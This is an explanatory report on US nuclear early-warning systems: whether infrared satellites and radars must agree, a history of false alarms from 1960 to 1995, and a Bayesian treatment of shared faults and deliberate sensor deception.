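Even the number of threat assessment conferences, six, is not a reliable count of false alarms. Hart and Goldwater's account of the four in 1979 and 1980 contradicts Marsh's statement that the sensor site had no sign of a launch in any of the six cases. One of the four followed the launch of four Soviet submarine missiles during training, and another began when a radar detected a falling rocket body. In June 1980 a duty officer called one partly to make sure that everyone knew there was no attack.

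The counts do not show how each conference ended, which is their most serious gap for judging dual phenomenology. A second sensor may have settled most of the 999 possible threats, or officers may have dismissed them on other grounds before any radar could have detected a missile. Hayes knows of no comparable public figures for recent years.

### Is a second sensor required?

People often say that the United States requires two kinds of sensor to agree before it treats an attack as real. Whether this is true depends on whom the requirement is supposed to bind.

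Dual phenomenology is clearly a design requirement for the system. Hart and Goldwater called it a "fundamental and critical design feature", and Strategic Command included it in the definition of warning coverage. But a system designed to provide two detections doesn't necessarily require anyone to wait for both.

The 2022 directive comes closest to a written rule about evidence. In it, Space Operations Command states that the satellites' warning outputs "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning". The 2011 instruction requires strategic missile warning to be unambiguous, so a report from satellites alone does not meet the military's own standard. The directive is mandatory for the units that run the sensors, but it sets no condition on a presidential order.

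According to Marsh's 1985 master's thesis, NORAD's commander in practice needed two families of sensors to report high confidence, but could still send the president a low-confidence assessment based on one. NORAD's current procedures are classified and may be stricter.

Some of the confusion comes from differing definitions. Marsh defined "launch under attack" as launching on a high-confidence assessment, which needs dual phenomenology, and "launch on warning" as launching on a low-confidence one. By those definitions, the United States had a policy of launch under attack, not launch on warning. The Joint Chiefs' dictionary, however, gave the two terms the same meaning and mentioned no second sensor. A claim that launch under attack requires dual phenomenology may therefore only repeat Marsh's definition.

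No public document described here makes the president's authority depend on how many sensors agree. Launch crews check that an order is genuine, but this check does not cover the warning behind it. A president could apparently order a launch after a warning from satellites alone, even if every adviser recommended waiting.

If the president could not order a launch until a second sensor, radar, had confirmed the attack, an enemy might prevent a launch under attack by destroying the radars first. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the "always/never" requirement: the forces must always be able to carry out a presidential order, and must never launch without one or by accident. Nuño and Standley, in War on the Rocks, describe a milder version of the confirmation problem in the sensors that detect nuclear explosions.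 When software needs several of them to agree before it issues a report, it is less likely to report a real explosion.

This flexibility protects against missing a real attack but somewhat weakens protection against a false warning. Someone who could fake only the infrared evidence probably couldn't produce a high-confidence assessment, but the public rules don't guarantee that the president would wait for one.

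### Faster warning for regional commanders

The military applies a different standard to theatre warning, which alerts forces in a region such as Europe or the Middle East to shorter-range missiles. These missiles may land within minutes, and the warning is mainly used to get people into shelter. A late report may lead to deaths, which is a greater harm than the interrupted night a false one may cause.

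Theatre commanders therefore adopted a strategy called "assured" warning, which, despite its name, favours the fastest possible report over an unambiguous one. According to the 2011 instruction, this brings "the increased likelihood of false event reports". The first unit to detect a launch starts a voice conference and reports at once. The Missile Warning Center then works out whether the event is real and passes on corrections, which include a worst case and identify any information it knows to be false.

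In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions to release a theatre report, such as pressing a release button twice. This prevents accidental release but does not involve a second person or a second sensor. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce the requirement to a single action, so the check becomes optional when a mistaken report might be most dangerous.

The Theater Event System, which produces these warnings, used the same infrared satellites and the same mission control station in Colorado as ITW/AA, although Strategic Command treated the two systems as separate. The station sent theatre and strategic data through separate channels, and the Missile Warning Center handled reports from both systems. A fault in the satellites or the control station could therefore produce a false theatre report and a false strategic report that seemed to support each other.

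Hayes worries that a regional incident could now escalate within minutes through this centralised system. In the 1980s, he writes, experts took some comfort from the loose links between regional commands, which might stop an error in one place from spreading. He infers the present risk from the system's structure and does not cite a case of such escalation. Still, a false theatre warning during a regional war could make a later strategic warning easier to believe.

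### Where the two streams meet

Infrared and radar reports come from separate equipment that detects different physical effects, but at several later points they pass through the same people, computers and links. The table lists these points and the checks that might still expose a false report.

| Shared point | What the two streams have in common | Possible check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units running the sensors | One parent organisation, with common support for cyber defence and intelligence | Separate squadrons and sites | Space Operations Command, for 2022 |
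| Procedures and system changes | One office that controls both | Review boards | Hayes, for 2011 |
| Communications | Networks that might carry false information | Several routes, including voice | DeGering, for 2016 |
| Message router and correlation computer | The same machines at the warning centre | Reports sent directly from the sensors | NSSA, for 1997 |
| Final assessment | One commander and staff | Officers at other command posts | Hart and Goldwater, for 1980 |

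Some sharing between the sensor streams is useful. Central control of changes stops one unit from altering its equipment in a way that breaks another's, and a second sensor only helps if somebody compares its reports with the first's. But a mistake at a shared point can affect both streams, and adding another radar would not remove it.

Direct reports from the sensors are probably the most useful check on the shared computers. In 1980, data from the satellites and from the coastal radars that watched for submarine missiles went straight to all four command posts, where officers outside NORAD could compare the data with NORAD's analysis. The other radars, including those that watched the Arctic for ICBMs, reported only to NORAD, so the other command posts depended on NORAD for radar evidence of an ICBM attack.

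After a faulty computer chip caused false alerts that June, the Strategic Air Command changed its instructions. Its duty officer had previously alerted the bombers on any indication of attack. Under most conditions, the officer now had to compare NORAD's report with the data coming directly from the sensors.

By 1997 the direct reports seem to have covered the Arctic radars too. NSSA describes users outside the warning centres receiving both the correlated warning and the uncorrelated sensor messages. If they still receive both, a false picture from the correlation computer should conflict with the direct reports. The check works only if someone looks at the direct reports in the few minutes available and is willing to believe them over the finished assessment.

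The communications links are harder to judge from public sources. DeGering warns of a "genuine risk" that hostile nations could feed NORAD false information because all its sensor reports travel over wider networks. The warning is general, and DeGering does not show that anyone could alter both streams consistently. More recently, Cortino and Murphy list "AI-enabled deception" among the disruptions that nuclear command systems must withstand. They add that moving towards internet-like networks makes this harder, since the new networks may not have been tested in every degraded condition.

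New data sources can also make the evidence look more independent than it is. In its budget for fiscal year 2021, the U.S. Air Force started a project to bring data from the missile-defence command network into the ITW/AA system at Cheyenne Mountain. This could give officers better tracks, but the missile-defence network already receives data from the infrared satellites and several of the warning radars. A track from the network may therefore come from a sensor whose report the officers have already counted.

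## False alarms sorted by where the fault lay

A false alarm is an unplanned test of the checks between the sensors and the president. The fault may lie in a sensor, in the lines that carry its reports, in the computers that process them, or in how people interpret a correct report. The location of the fault matters because each check covers only part of this chain.

The table sorts eight alarms by where the fault lay. Six were American, one was Soviet and one was Russian.

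| Date | Apparent threat | Fault | What exposed it | Time taken | Furthest known alert measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | Missiles over the Arctic | Sensor | Check at the radar site | Unknown | NORAD's highest alert level |
| May 1967 | Jamming of three radars | Sensors, from one cause | Solar forecasters | Unknown | Bombers ready for take-off |
| 3 October 1979 | One submarine missile | Sensor, cause disputed | Silence of a second radar; no impact | Minutes | Threat assessment conference |
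| September 1983 | Five American ICBMs | Sensor | An officer's judgement | About 5 minutes | None known |
| November 1961 | Loss of contact with the radars | Communications | A bomber's radio | Minutes | Bomber engines started |
| 9 November 1979 | Massive missile attack | Processing | Direct sensor data | 6–8 minutes | Fighters and command aircraft in the air |
| June 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles | Processing | Direct sensor data; inconsistent displays | Minutes | Bomber engines started; command aircraft in the air |
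| January 1995 | One submarine missile | Interpretation | Satellites; the rocket's path | About 10 minutes | Russian president's nuclear command system activated |

### Faults in the sensors

On 5 October 1960 the new radar at Thule indicated a massive Soviet attack, with a stated certainty of 99.9 per cent according to Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015). The radar had detected the Moon rising over Norway. An echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, and by then the radar has sent out many more pulses. A computer that matches the echo to one of the later pulses will place the object a few thousand kilometres away instead of 384,000.

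The United States had no working warning satellites in 1960, so NORAD could not consult a second kind of sensor. According to Scripps News' *That One Time The Moon Nearly Sparked Nuclear War*, NORAD called Greenland and had someone check the radar. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was visiting New York, which made an attack implausible. Accounts of the alarm's size differ widely. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* describes dozens of missiles and NORAD at its highest alert level, but a newspaper report from just over a year after the event mentions a single ICBM.

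The alarm of 3 October 1979 was a better test of a second sensor. At four in the morning the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, then military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles (280 kilometres) off Oregon. Odom wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the duty officer considered bringing Brzezinski and the secretary of defense into the call, but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

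Odom called it "a very chilling experience" to hear NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" while he wondered how to use the four or five minutes left. NORAD evidently meant that the radar seemed to be working, since no other sensor had reported anything. A few weeks earlier, the radar in North Dakota had also reported a track with high confidence. The track was accurate, but the object was a piece of space debris falling out of orbit.

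Hart and Goldwater blamed the October alarm on a falling rocket body, as did the GAO report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). But two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) had reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that further investigation made a falling Soviet object look "less probable", and that the radar's software should have recognised one anyway.

The silent second radar was useful in October 1979 because whatever misled the first had not affected it. In May 1967 a single cause affected all three Arctic warning radars at once, as *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* (Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues, 2016) describes. On 23 May a group of sunspots produced what was then the strongest burst of solar radio noise on record at some frequencies. The Sun was low in the sky and in view of the radars in Alaska, Greenland and England, so the noise interfered with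 all three, and it would probably have interfered with a fourth radar of the same type. Commanders took the interference for jamming, which they regarded as a potential act of war.

The independent evidence came from observatories that watched the Sun. The Air Force had a small solar forecasting unit, which had started in 1965 with one forecaster and one observer and now worked in NORAD's complex under Cheyenne Mountain. Its staff persuaded senior officers that the Sun was the likely cause. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* reports that bomber crews were by then preparing for take-off, and that some may have gone as far as the runway. The bombers might have been very hard to recall after take-off, because the solar storm was also disrupting the radio links commanders would have used.

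The evidence for this account is good for the solar interference but weaker for the military alert. Nobody was measuring solar noise at the radars' exact frequency, but readings at nearby frequencies were so high that Knipp and colleagues consider strong interference "virtually certain". They base their account of the military response largely on the memories of officers involved, some of them co-authors, and on memorial tributes to the forecasters' commander. An official Air Force history refers only to a "near incident".

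Solar noise can also look like incoming missiles on radar. In July 2002, after a large flare, a NORAD radar site mistakenly reported that it had "painted multiple inbounds" (detected several incoming objects). Forecasters had already issued a warning about the flare.

The best-known sensor fault occurred in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983, when Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a satellite control centre south of Moscow, received a report that the United States had launched one ICBM and then four more. The satellite had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the Soviet satellites viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, near the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would appear against black space instead of sunlit cloud. This design was meant to prevent false alarms from reflections,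 but it only made them less likely.

Petrov reported a false alarm after about five minutes. He later gave several reasons: a real first strike would have used far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new satellites, and the ground radars had detected nothing. The last reason could hardly have justified his judgement at the time, because the radars would have detected nothing after five minutes in a real attack either. Forden and colleagues say that Russia's satellites would detect a Minuteman launch "tens of minutes" before the missiles rose above its radars' horizon, and even if the true gap is shorter than that, it is more than five minutes. The radars confirmed his judgement only later, when they still detected nothing.

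### When the lines go dead

On 24 November 1961, the Strategic Air Command lost contact with NORAD and the warning radars. No sensor had reported a missile, but the loss of contact was alarming in itself because, as Disaster-Wise (2014) notes, most analysts expected a Soviet first strike to begin with sabotage.

Accounts disagree about what went wrong at the point in Colorado where the lines met. Phillips attributes the failure to a small fire, Disaster-Wise to a telephone technician's error, and Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* to a switch belonging to AT&T. A newspaper report that seems to describe the same night, *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U.S. Bombers to Runways*, says the Strategic Air Command was proud of its response because the alarm had confirmed that half its bombers could be ready to take off within 15 minutes.

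By 1980, NORAD was continuously sending messages to the other command posts so that officers could tell a dead line from one with nothing to report. These messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go, so one wrong digit could make a message look like a real attack.

### False data after the sensors

At 2.26 a.m. in Washington on 3 June 1980, the Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. A 46-cent chip had failed in the equipment that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages, and it was randomly replacing some zeros with twos. The Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD, where the staff had no sign of a launch. They could not see the false numbers because NORAD had no display of the messages it was sending.

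Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognised the error within minutes, for three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers. The second and third clues existed only because the fault was random. If the false numbers had been plausible and the same everywhere, officers would have had to rely on the lack of sensor detections.

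Bomber crews started their engines during the alarm, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. Three days later NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false missiles reappeared, and some bomber crews started their engines again. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officers handled this second alarm without a threat assessment conference, but GAO lists one for that day.

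The alarm of 9 November 1979 was a harder test because the false data came from a simulation of a Soviet attack and so formed a coherent picture of one. The simulation entered NORAD's live display and went out automatically to the other command posts. According to the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles. NORAD's operations staff could not immediately tell that the data were false.

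In a report that Odom (1979) passed on in *NORAD False Alarm*, Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, explained to Carter how officers found out that the alarm was false. Within a minute, officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that the data they received directly from the sensors did not match NORAD's display. The satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles, although the display showed more than 200 on their way. Staff at the warning centre also checked with the radar sites, which reported no attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

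Both kinds of sensor contradicted the display, but either would have been enough, because officers could read its data without going through NORAD's computer.

Brown wrote that the conference reached a firm conclusion in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that NORAD took eight. If a submarine missile had been fifteen minutes from its target, the formal finding could have come at or just before the deadline for a launch order, and the doubts officers raised in the first minute would have mattered much more than the finding.

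Accounts differ on how far the alert went. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president on board. Brown assured Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. But Forden and colleagues describe missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs and preparing to launch, and Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert.

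The cause is also uncertain. Many accounts blame someone who loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) disputes this, explaining that NORAD was using the simulation to test its computers and that the data somehow passed into the live system. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure in four months of tests. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but was refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, it got a separate $16 million test facility.

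A well-known story from this period suggests that a correction can reach the command posts before it reaches the White House. Robert Gates, who later became secretary of defense, recalled that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski intended to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball puts them on 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because the hour fits and because a chip turning zeros into twos could produce the number 2,200. If Gates had the rest of the story right, Brzezinski still believed in the attack for some time after the duty officers had begun to doubt it.

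After June 1980, NORAD stopped using the attack format for its test messages and installed a display of everything it sent out. The command centres also kept voice circuits open to identify false displays quickly. Engineers added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender calculates a number from a message's contents and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the results differ, the message changed on the way. The check is a good defence against a faulty chip, but it cannot detect a message that was false from the start.

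### Real rockets, wrongly interpreted

A warning can be false even when the sensors are right. On 15 March 1980, a Soviet submarine fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, during a training exercise. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, noted that launches there were not unusual, but the area where one missile might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Confirming the launch would not have helped, because officers needed a better estimate of where the missile was going.

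The Norwegian rocket launch of 25 January 1995 was more dangerous because it resembled part of an attack plan. American and Norwegian scientists launched the rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but by most accounts the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews.

Forden and colleagues show why the radars could have mistaken the rocket for a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. The rocket had four stages, and the first two fell away below the radars' horizon. The burnt-out third stage then trailed behind the rocket much as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The rocket also shed its nose cone at about the same height and speed as a Trident does.

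The rocket was flying away from Russia, but it crossed the path that ICBMs from the main American missile fields would take to Moscow, so Russian officers could have feared that it carried warheads meant to explode high up and blind the radars before a larger attack. If so, American ICBMs should have been in flight or about to launch. Russian satellites watching those missile fields detected no launches. The satellites could not see the parts of the Atlantic and Pacific from which other Tridents might come, which may explain why Russian leaders followed the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. President Boris Yeltsin reported that the launch had led him to activate Russia's mobile nuclear command system, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019).

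The satellites could not identify the rocket, but they made the most dangerous explanation of it much less likely. The second sensor served a somewhat different purpose here, since the first was working properly. This account is partly a reconstruction, because Russia has never released official details and Forden and colleagues inferred the satellites' role from what Russia had in orbit at the time.

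### Which checks the record supports

A second sensor can expose a fault in the first, and when the fault lies further down the warning chain, officers can find it by checking the sensor data directly. These cases fit both ideas but support the second more strongly. Direct sensor data showed that the attack warnings of November 1979 and June 1980 were false, and direct contact with a radar site resolved the alarms of 1960 and 1961.

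There is little evidence that infrared and radar can correct each other. The United States had no working warning satellites during the three alarms of the 1960s. In October 1979 the second sensor was another radar, and in 1983 Petrov decided before the radars could have helped. The 1995 alarm is the best example, but it depends on an inference. Dual phenomenology may still have settled many less famous alarms, but the conference counts do not show how many.

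Checking directly with a sensor site also has limits, because it requires a working line and staff who can recognise a mistake. In 1961 the Strategic Air Command had no working line until it found a bomber in the right place. Staff at the site could trace the echoes to the Moon in 1960, but in October 1979 a false report was still given high confidence until the reported missile failed to arrive.

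These episodes reassured Brown and Senators Hart and Goldwater. Brown told Carter that the system had corrected its errors before they could spread, and the senators wrote that the June alarms had in no way brought the country close to nuclear war. But GAO testified to Congress in 1985 that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

The political scientist Scott Sagan, author of *The Limits of Safety*, argues, in the National Security Archive's summary, that officials learned too little because they blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes when the design of the command system was also at fault. Brown's experience gives this some support. In November 1979 he told Carter that new rules for the test computer had made a repeat impossible. He may have been right about that computer, but a different fault produced another false warning of attack seven months later. The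 engineers had less success preventing errors than the officers had catching them.

Sagan also points out that a false alarm could have coincided with a real Soviet missile test. This is a serious objection to being much reassured by the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, which officers could dismiss because the sensors were detecting nothing. The training launch of March 1980 came less than three months before the chip failed. If the two had happened together, the satellites would have detected real launches while the displays showed an attack, and officers would have had to work out that most of the missiles on the displays did not exist. A political crisis would have made this harder. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that low tensions in November 1979 made people sceptical of the warning from the start.

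Eight alarms over 35 years, in two countries and with changing equipment, are too few to estimate a failure rate from. The list is also incomplete. Hart and Goldwater report that NORAD kept no records of false data from its own computers and communications equipment before June 1980, although its spokesmen thought such errors might occur two or three times a year. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without leading to alert measures.

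None of these alarms is known to have been deliberate. In November 1979 and June 1980, the two cases most like a faked attack, false data appeared on the displays while the sensors and their direct lines kept working normally. There is no public case in which officers had to recognise a false attack when someone had also falsified the sensor data used to check it.

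## How much a second sensor adds: the arithmetic of independence

Too few false alarms have been recorded to show how far an officer should trust two sensors that agree. Probability theory cannot supply the missing data, but it does show that the answer depends heavily on how often a single cause makes both sensors wrong at once.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. A sensor may report an attack because it detected a real one, or it may report one falsely on a day without an attack. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of an attack once a sensor has reported one is the share of all such reports that come from real attacks.

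Let p be the probability of an attack on a given day before anyone looks at the sensors, which statisticians call the prior. Let s be the probability that a sensor reports a real attack, and q the probability that it reports an attack on a day when there is none. After one report, the probability of an attack is

sp / (sp + q(1 − p))

where sp is the chance of a real attack that the sensor reports, and q(1 − p) is the chance of a false report.

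"Probability" here means a degree of belief, since there are no past nuclear missile attacks from which to calculate a frequency. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck, uses the word in this sense for signals from radars and satellites.

### One sensor, then two

These numbers are illustrative, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million. Suppose also that each type of sensor falsely shows a mass attack on one day in 1,000 and detects a real one 95 per cent of the time.

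Over a billion days there would be 1,000 real attacks, and one sensor would report 950 of them. It would also report about a million attacks that were not happening, so an officer who sees a report should put the chance of a real attack at about 0.1 per cent. The sensor is right on 99.9 per cent of peaceful days, but nearly all its alarms are false because peaceful days are so much more common than attacks.

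If the officer also has a second type of sensor, whose errors are independent of the first's, both sensors would report about 900 of the 1,000 real attacks. Both would falsely report an attack on the same day only 1,000 times, because each does so on one day in 1,000 and the two chances multiply. After both report an attack, the officer should therefore believe there is about a 47 per cent chance that it is real. That is almost 500 times the chance after one sensor's report, though a false alarm is still slightly more likely than an attack.

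A second sensor is also useful when it reports nothing. If the satellites report an attack, but the radars are working, have had time to detect it and report nothing, the estimated probability of an attack falls from 0.1 per cent to about 0.005 per cent.

### When both sensors share a fault

Multiplying the two false-report rates is valid only if the errors are independent. In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together, as when false data enter a computer that handles reports from both sensors. Reliability engineers often represent such failures with β (beta), the share of each component's failures that come from a shared cause.

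In the example, each sensor still gives a false report on a fraction q of days. A share β of those reports now appears on both sensors at once, and the rest occur independently. The probability that both sensors falsely report an attack on the same day becomes

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term is the rate of shared faults and the second is the rate of coincidences. If q is one in 1,000, a coincidence happens about once in a million days. A β of 0.1 per cent makes shared faults equally frequent, which doubles the joint rate. A β of 10 per cent raises the joint rate to about one day in 10,000, almost all of it from shared faults.

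The table shows how strongly an officer should believe that an attack is real after each kind of evidence. The last column is for a crisis in which the daily chance of a real attack has risen to one in 1,000.

| Evidence | Belief in calm times | Belief in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports an attack | 0.1% | 49% |
| Two report, β = 0 | 47% | 99.9% |
| Two report, β = 1% | 7.6% | 99% |
| Two report, β = 10% | 0.9% | 90% |
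| One reports, the other is silent | 0.005% | 5% |

Analysts should therefore trust agreement between the sensors less than the independent calculation suggests. Even if β is 10 per cent, so that nine in ten of each sensor's false reports arise independently of the other sensor, agreement in calm times justifies only a 0.9 per cent belief that an attack is under way, compared with 47 per cent if the sensors were fully independent.

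Real officers would want the two reports to match in time and place, not just to arrive on the same day. This requirement greatly reduces the risk of coincidence. If the reports have to come within 27 minutes of each other, belief with independent sensors rises from 47 per cent to 96 per cent. But a shared fault can produce both reports at the same moment, so with β at 10 per cent, belief stays at about 0.9 per cent. Matching tracks make the warning more credible only if a shared fault would be unlikely to produce them. A random hardware fault probably wouldn't, but a simulated attack might.

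Adding a third sensor does not solve the problem either if the same cause can affect it. With β at 10 per cent, the belief that an attack is under way is slightly lower after three matching reports than after two, because three sensors are less likely than two to all detect a real attack. Reducing β from 10 to 1 per cent would raise the belief more than eightfold.

Shared faults matter much less when the second sensor reports nothing. The figures in the table's last row hardly change when β rises from zero to 10 per cent, because a shared fault makes the sensors agree, and in this case they disagree. So a second sensor may be a reliable way to dismiss a false alarm even when it is a poor way to confirm a real attack.

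The public record cannot establish the value of β. With the example's figures, a β of 10 per cent would produce a joint false report about once every 27 years, but there would still be about a one-in-six chance of seeing none in fifty years. A clean record of that length therefore could not distinguish a β of 10 per cent from zero with any confidence, even though the two values imply very different beliefs.

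### The same evidence in a crisis

In a crisis, the same two reports can justify a much stronger belief that an attack is under way. With the prior at one in 1,000 and β at 10 per cent, agreement between the sensors raises the probability of an attack to about 90 per cent. This is because a real attack that both sensors detect is now about nine times as likely as the shared fault, which still occurs on one day in 10,000.

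This reasoning is sound if the prior is right, but nobody can measure the prior. If the crisis has raised the daily chance of an attack only to one in 10,000, the officers' belief that the attack is real should be 47 per cent after the sensors agree. At one in 100,000, it should be 8 per cent. The officers may know their sensors well but the other government's intentions badly, and a different estimate of those intentions can change the answer from "probably false" to "almost certainly real".

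Bruce Blair, quoted in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), says NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, which covers signs that an enemy is preparing to attack. He says positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. This conflicts with Marsh's description, in which high confidence needed two families of sensors. If Blair is right, intelligence that an enemy was preparing to attack during a crisis could take the place of one of the sensors.

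In the worked example, it is reasonable to give a crisis the same weight as a second sensor report, because one report multiplies the odds of an attack by 950 and the crisis multiplies them by about 1,000. One report in a crisis and two independent reports in calm times therefore both put the probability of an attack at nearly half. But if a real crisis multiplied the odds by only ten, one report should put the probability at about 1 per cent, and it would be a serious mistake to call that "high confidence".

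Intelligence also differs from a sensor in that signs of enemy preparation can persist for weeks, whereas a false sensor report may be over in minutes. Throughout those weeks, a false report from either sensor would supply the second indication needed. In the example, one sensor or the other gives a false report about one day in 500, so a 30-day crisis would have roughly a 6 per cent chance of producing a mistaken high-confidence assessment.

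According to Blair, NORAD worried that saboteurs might disable a sensor before an attack, and considered the risk serious enough to justify counting an unexplained outage in a crisis as a sign of attack. That is defensible, since an attacker would have reason to disable the radars. But it means that a radar that has stopped working could help confirm a false satellite report that a working radar would have exposed by detecting nothing.

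### A deceiver who reaches both channels

So far we have assumed that false reports are accidents. Suppose now that a deceiver can sometimes make both the infrared and radar channels report a false attack. Let d be the probability, on any given day, that there is no attack and the deceiver makes both channels report one.

When both sensors report an attack, there are now three explanations: a real attack, an accident and the deceiver. The belief in an attack should be

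s²p / (s²p + d + accidents)

where "accidents" stands for the joint rate of accidental false reports. The most favourable case is one in which the sensors never miss an attack and never err by accident. Then s is 1, the last term is zero, and the belief is p/(p + d). Any weakness in the sensors makes it lower, so p/(p + d) is a ceiling.

More sensors of the same kind cannot raise this ceiling. If the deceiver can reach all of them, they will all show the false attack, and d stays in the formula unchanged. If a successful deception is exactly as likely as a real attack, the ceiling is 50 per cent whether there are two sensors or ten. With ten sensors that each miss 5 per cent of attacks, confidence that an attack is real should be only about 37 per cent after all ten report one, since a real attack would often fail to register on at least one of them.

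If deception is ten times as likely as an attack, the ceiling is 9 per cent, and if it is a tenth as likely, the ceiling is 91 per cent. The result depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two probabilities. The historical record does not help to estimate that ratio, because there is no known case of either event. Fifty years without either event is consistent with a daily probability as high as about one in 6,000 for each.

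The ceiling applies to what an officer ought to believe. An officer who has not considered deception, or thinks it impossible, would leave d out of the calculation and could reach 99 per cent confidence or more on the same evidence. That officer might feel more certain with each sensor that agreed, which is presumably what the deceiver would want.

A crisis may not ease the problem, because a deceiver can wait for one. If p rises to one in 1,000 a day while d stays at one in a million, the ceiling rises to 99.9 per cent. But suppose that crises take up one day in 1,000, or about one 13-day crisis every 36 years, and that the deceiver saves every attempt for those days. The chance of deception on a crisis day is then also one in 1,000, and the ceiling returns to 50 per cent. Accidents might become somewhat more common in a crisis, but they are not deliberately timed to coincide with one.

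One sensor that the deceiver cannot reach protects better against a faked warning than any number of sensors within reach. If an officer requires that sensor's agreement, the deception succeeds only if the sensor gives an accidental false report on the same day. The chance of success therefore falls from d to d times q, a thousandth as much in the example. If deception and attack are equally likely, and accidents on the first two sensors are negligible, agreement from this third sensor raises the officer's belief in an attack to 99.9 per cent. If it reports nothing, the belief drops to about 4 per cent.

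### Missing a real attack

Requiring two confirmations makes false alarms rarer, but it also makes commanders more likely to fail to recognise a real attack in time. Statisticians call the two mistakes Type I and Type II errors. Which label applies to which mistake depends on whether one starts by assuming an attack or no attack. Marsh uses "Type I" for a missed attack and "Type II" for a false alarm, as do Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck.

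In the worked example, each sensor misses 5 per cent of attacks. If both have to report an attack to confirm it, and they miss independently, almost 10 per cent of attacks will go unconfirmed. The next table compares several rules, including one that requires reports from any two of three sensors.

| Rule for accepting an attack as real | Average time between false acceptances, β = 0 | The same, β = 10% | Real attacks missed |
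|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors | 1.4 years | 1.4 years | 0.25% |
| One sensor alone | 2.7 years | 2.7 years | 5% |
| Both of two sensors | 2,700 years | 27 years | 10% |
| Any two of three sensors | 910 years | 27 years | 0.7% |

Adding sensors can reduce both kinds of error at once. The two-of-three rule, for example, makes fewer errors of each kind than a single sensor does. Marsh writes that lowering the chance of one error always raises the chance of the other, which is true of a fixed set of sensors, where the only choice is how much evidence to demand. The shared fault still limits the two-of-three rule, which does no better in the third column than the rule with two sensors.

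These miss rates also assume that the attacker has not disabled either type of sensor and that the second report arrives before the deadline for a launch order. In a submarine attack, the report may arrive too late.

The amount of evidence needed before launching depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that launching on a false warning would be 100 times as bad as failing to launch before a real attack arrived. Launching would then be the better choice only if the probability of a real attack exceeded about 99 per cent. In the crisis example with β at 10 per cent, agreement between the two sensors gives a probability of 90 per cent, well short of that threshold.

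The ratio of 100 is arbitrary, but there are good reasons to think the true ratio is high. A mistaken launch would start a nuclear war that need not have happened. In a real attack, neither waiting nor launching would save the people under the incoming warheads. By waiting, the country would lose mainly the missiles in its silos and perhaps some of its ability to command the rest. Its submarines at sea could still retaliate. A planner who doubted that an order would reach them would put the ratio lower.

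The answer also depends on the action. Bombers can take off on weak evidence and return if the warning proves false, so a lower threshold makes sense for them than for missiles. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, by Blum and Paté-Cornell, examines an intelligence analyst's related choice between alerting a superior now and waiting to learn more. The analyst has to weigh signals that may be "independent or correlated", update the prior and consider how quickly the situation is changing.

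### Published estimates

Several researchers have tried to replace illustrative numbers with real ones. Their results differ enormously, largely because they made different assumptions about what the few available data represent.

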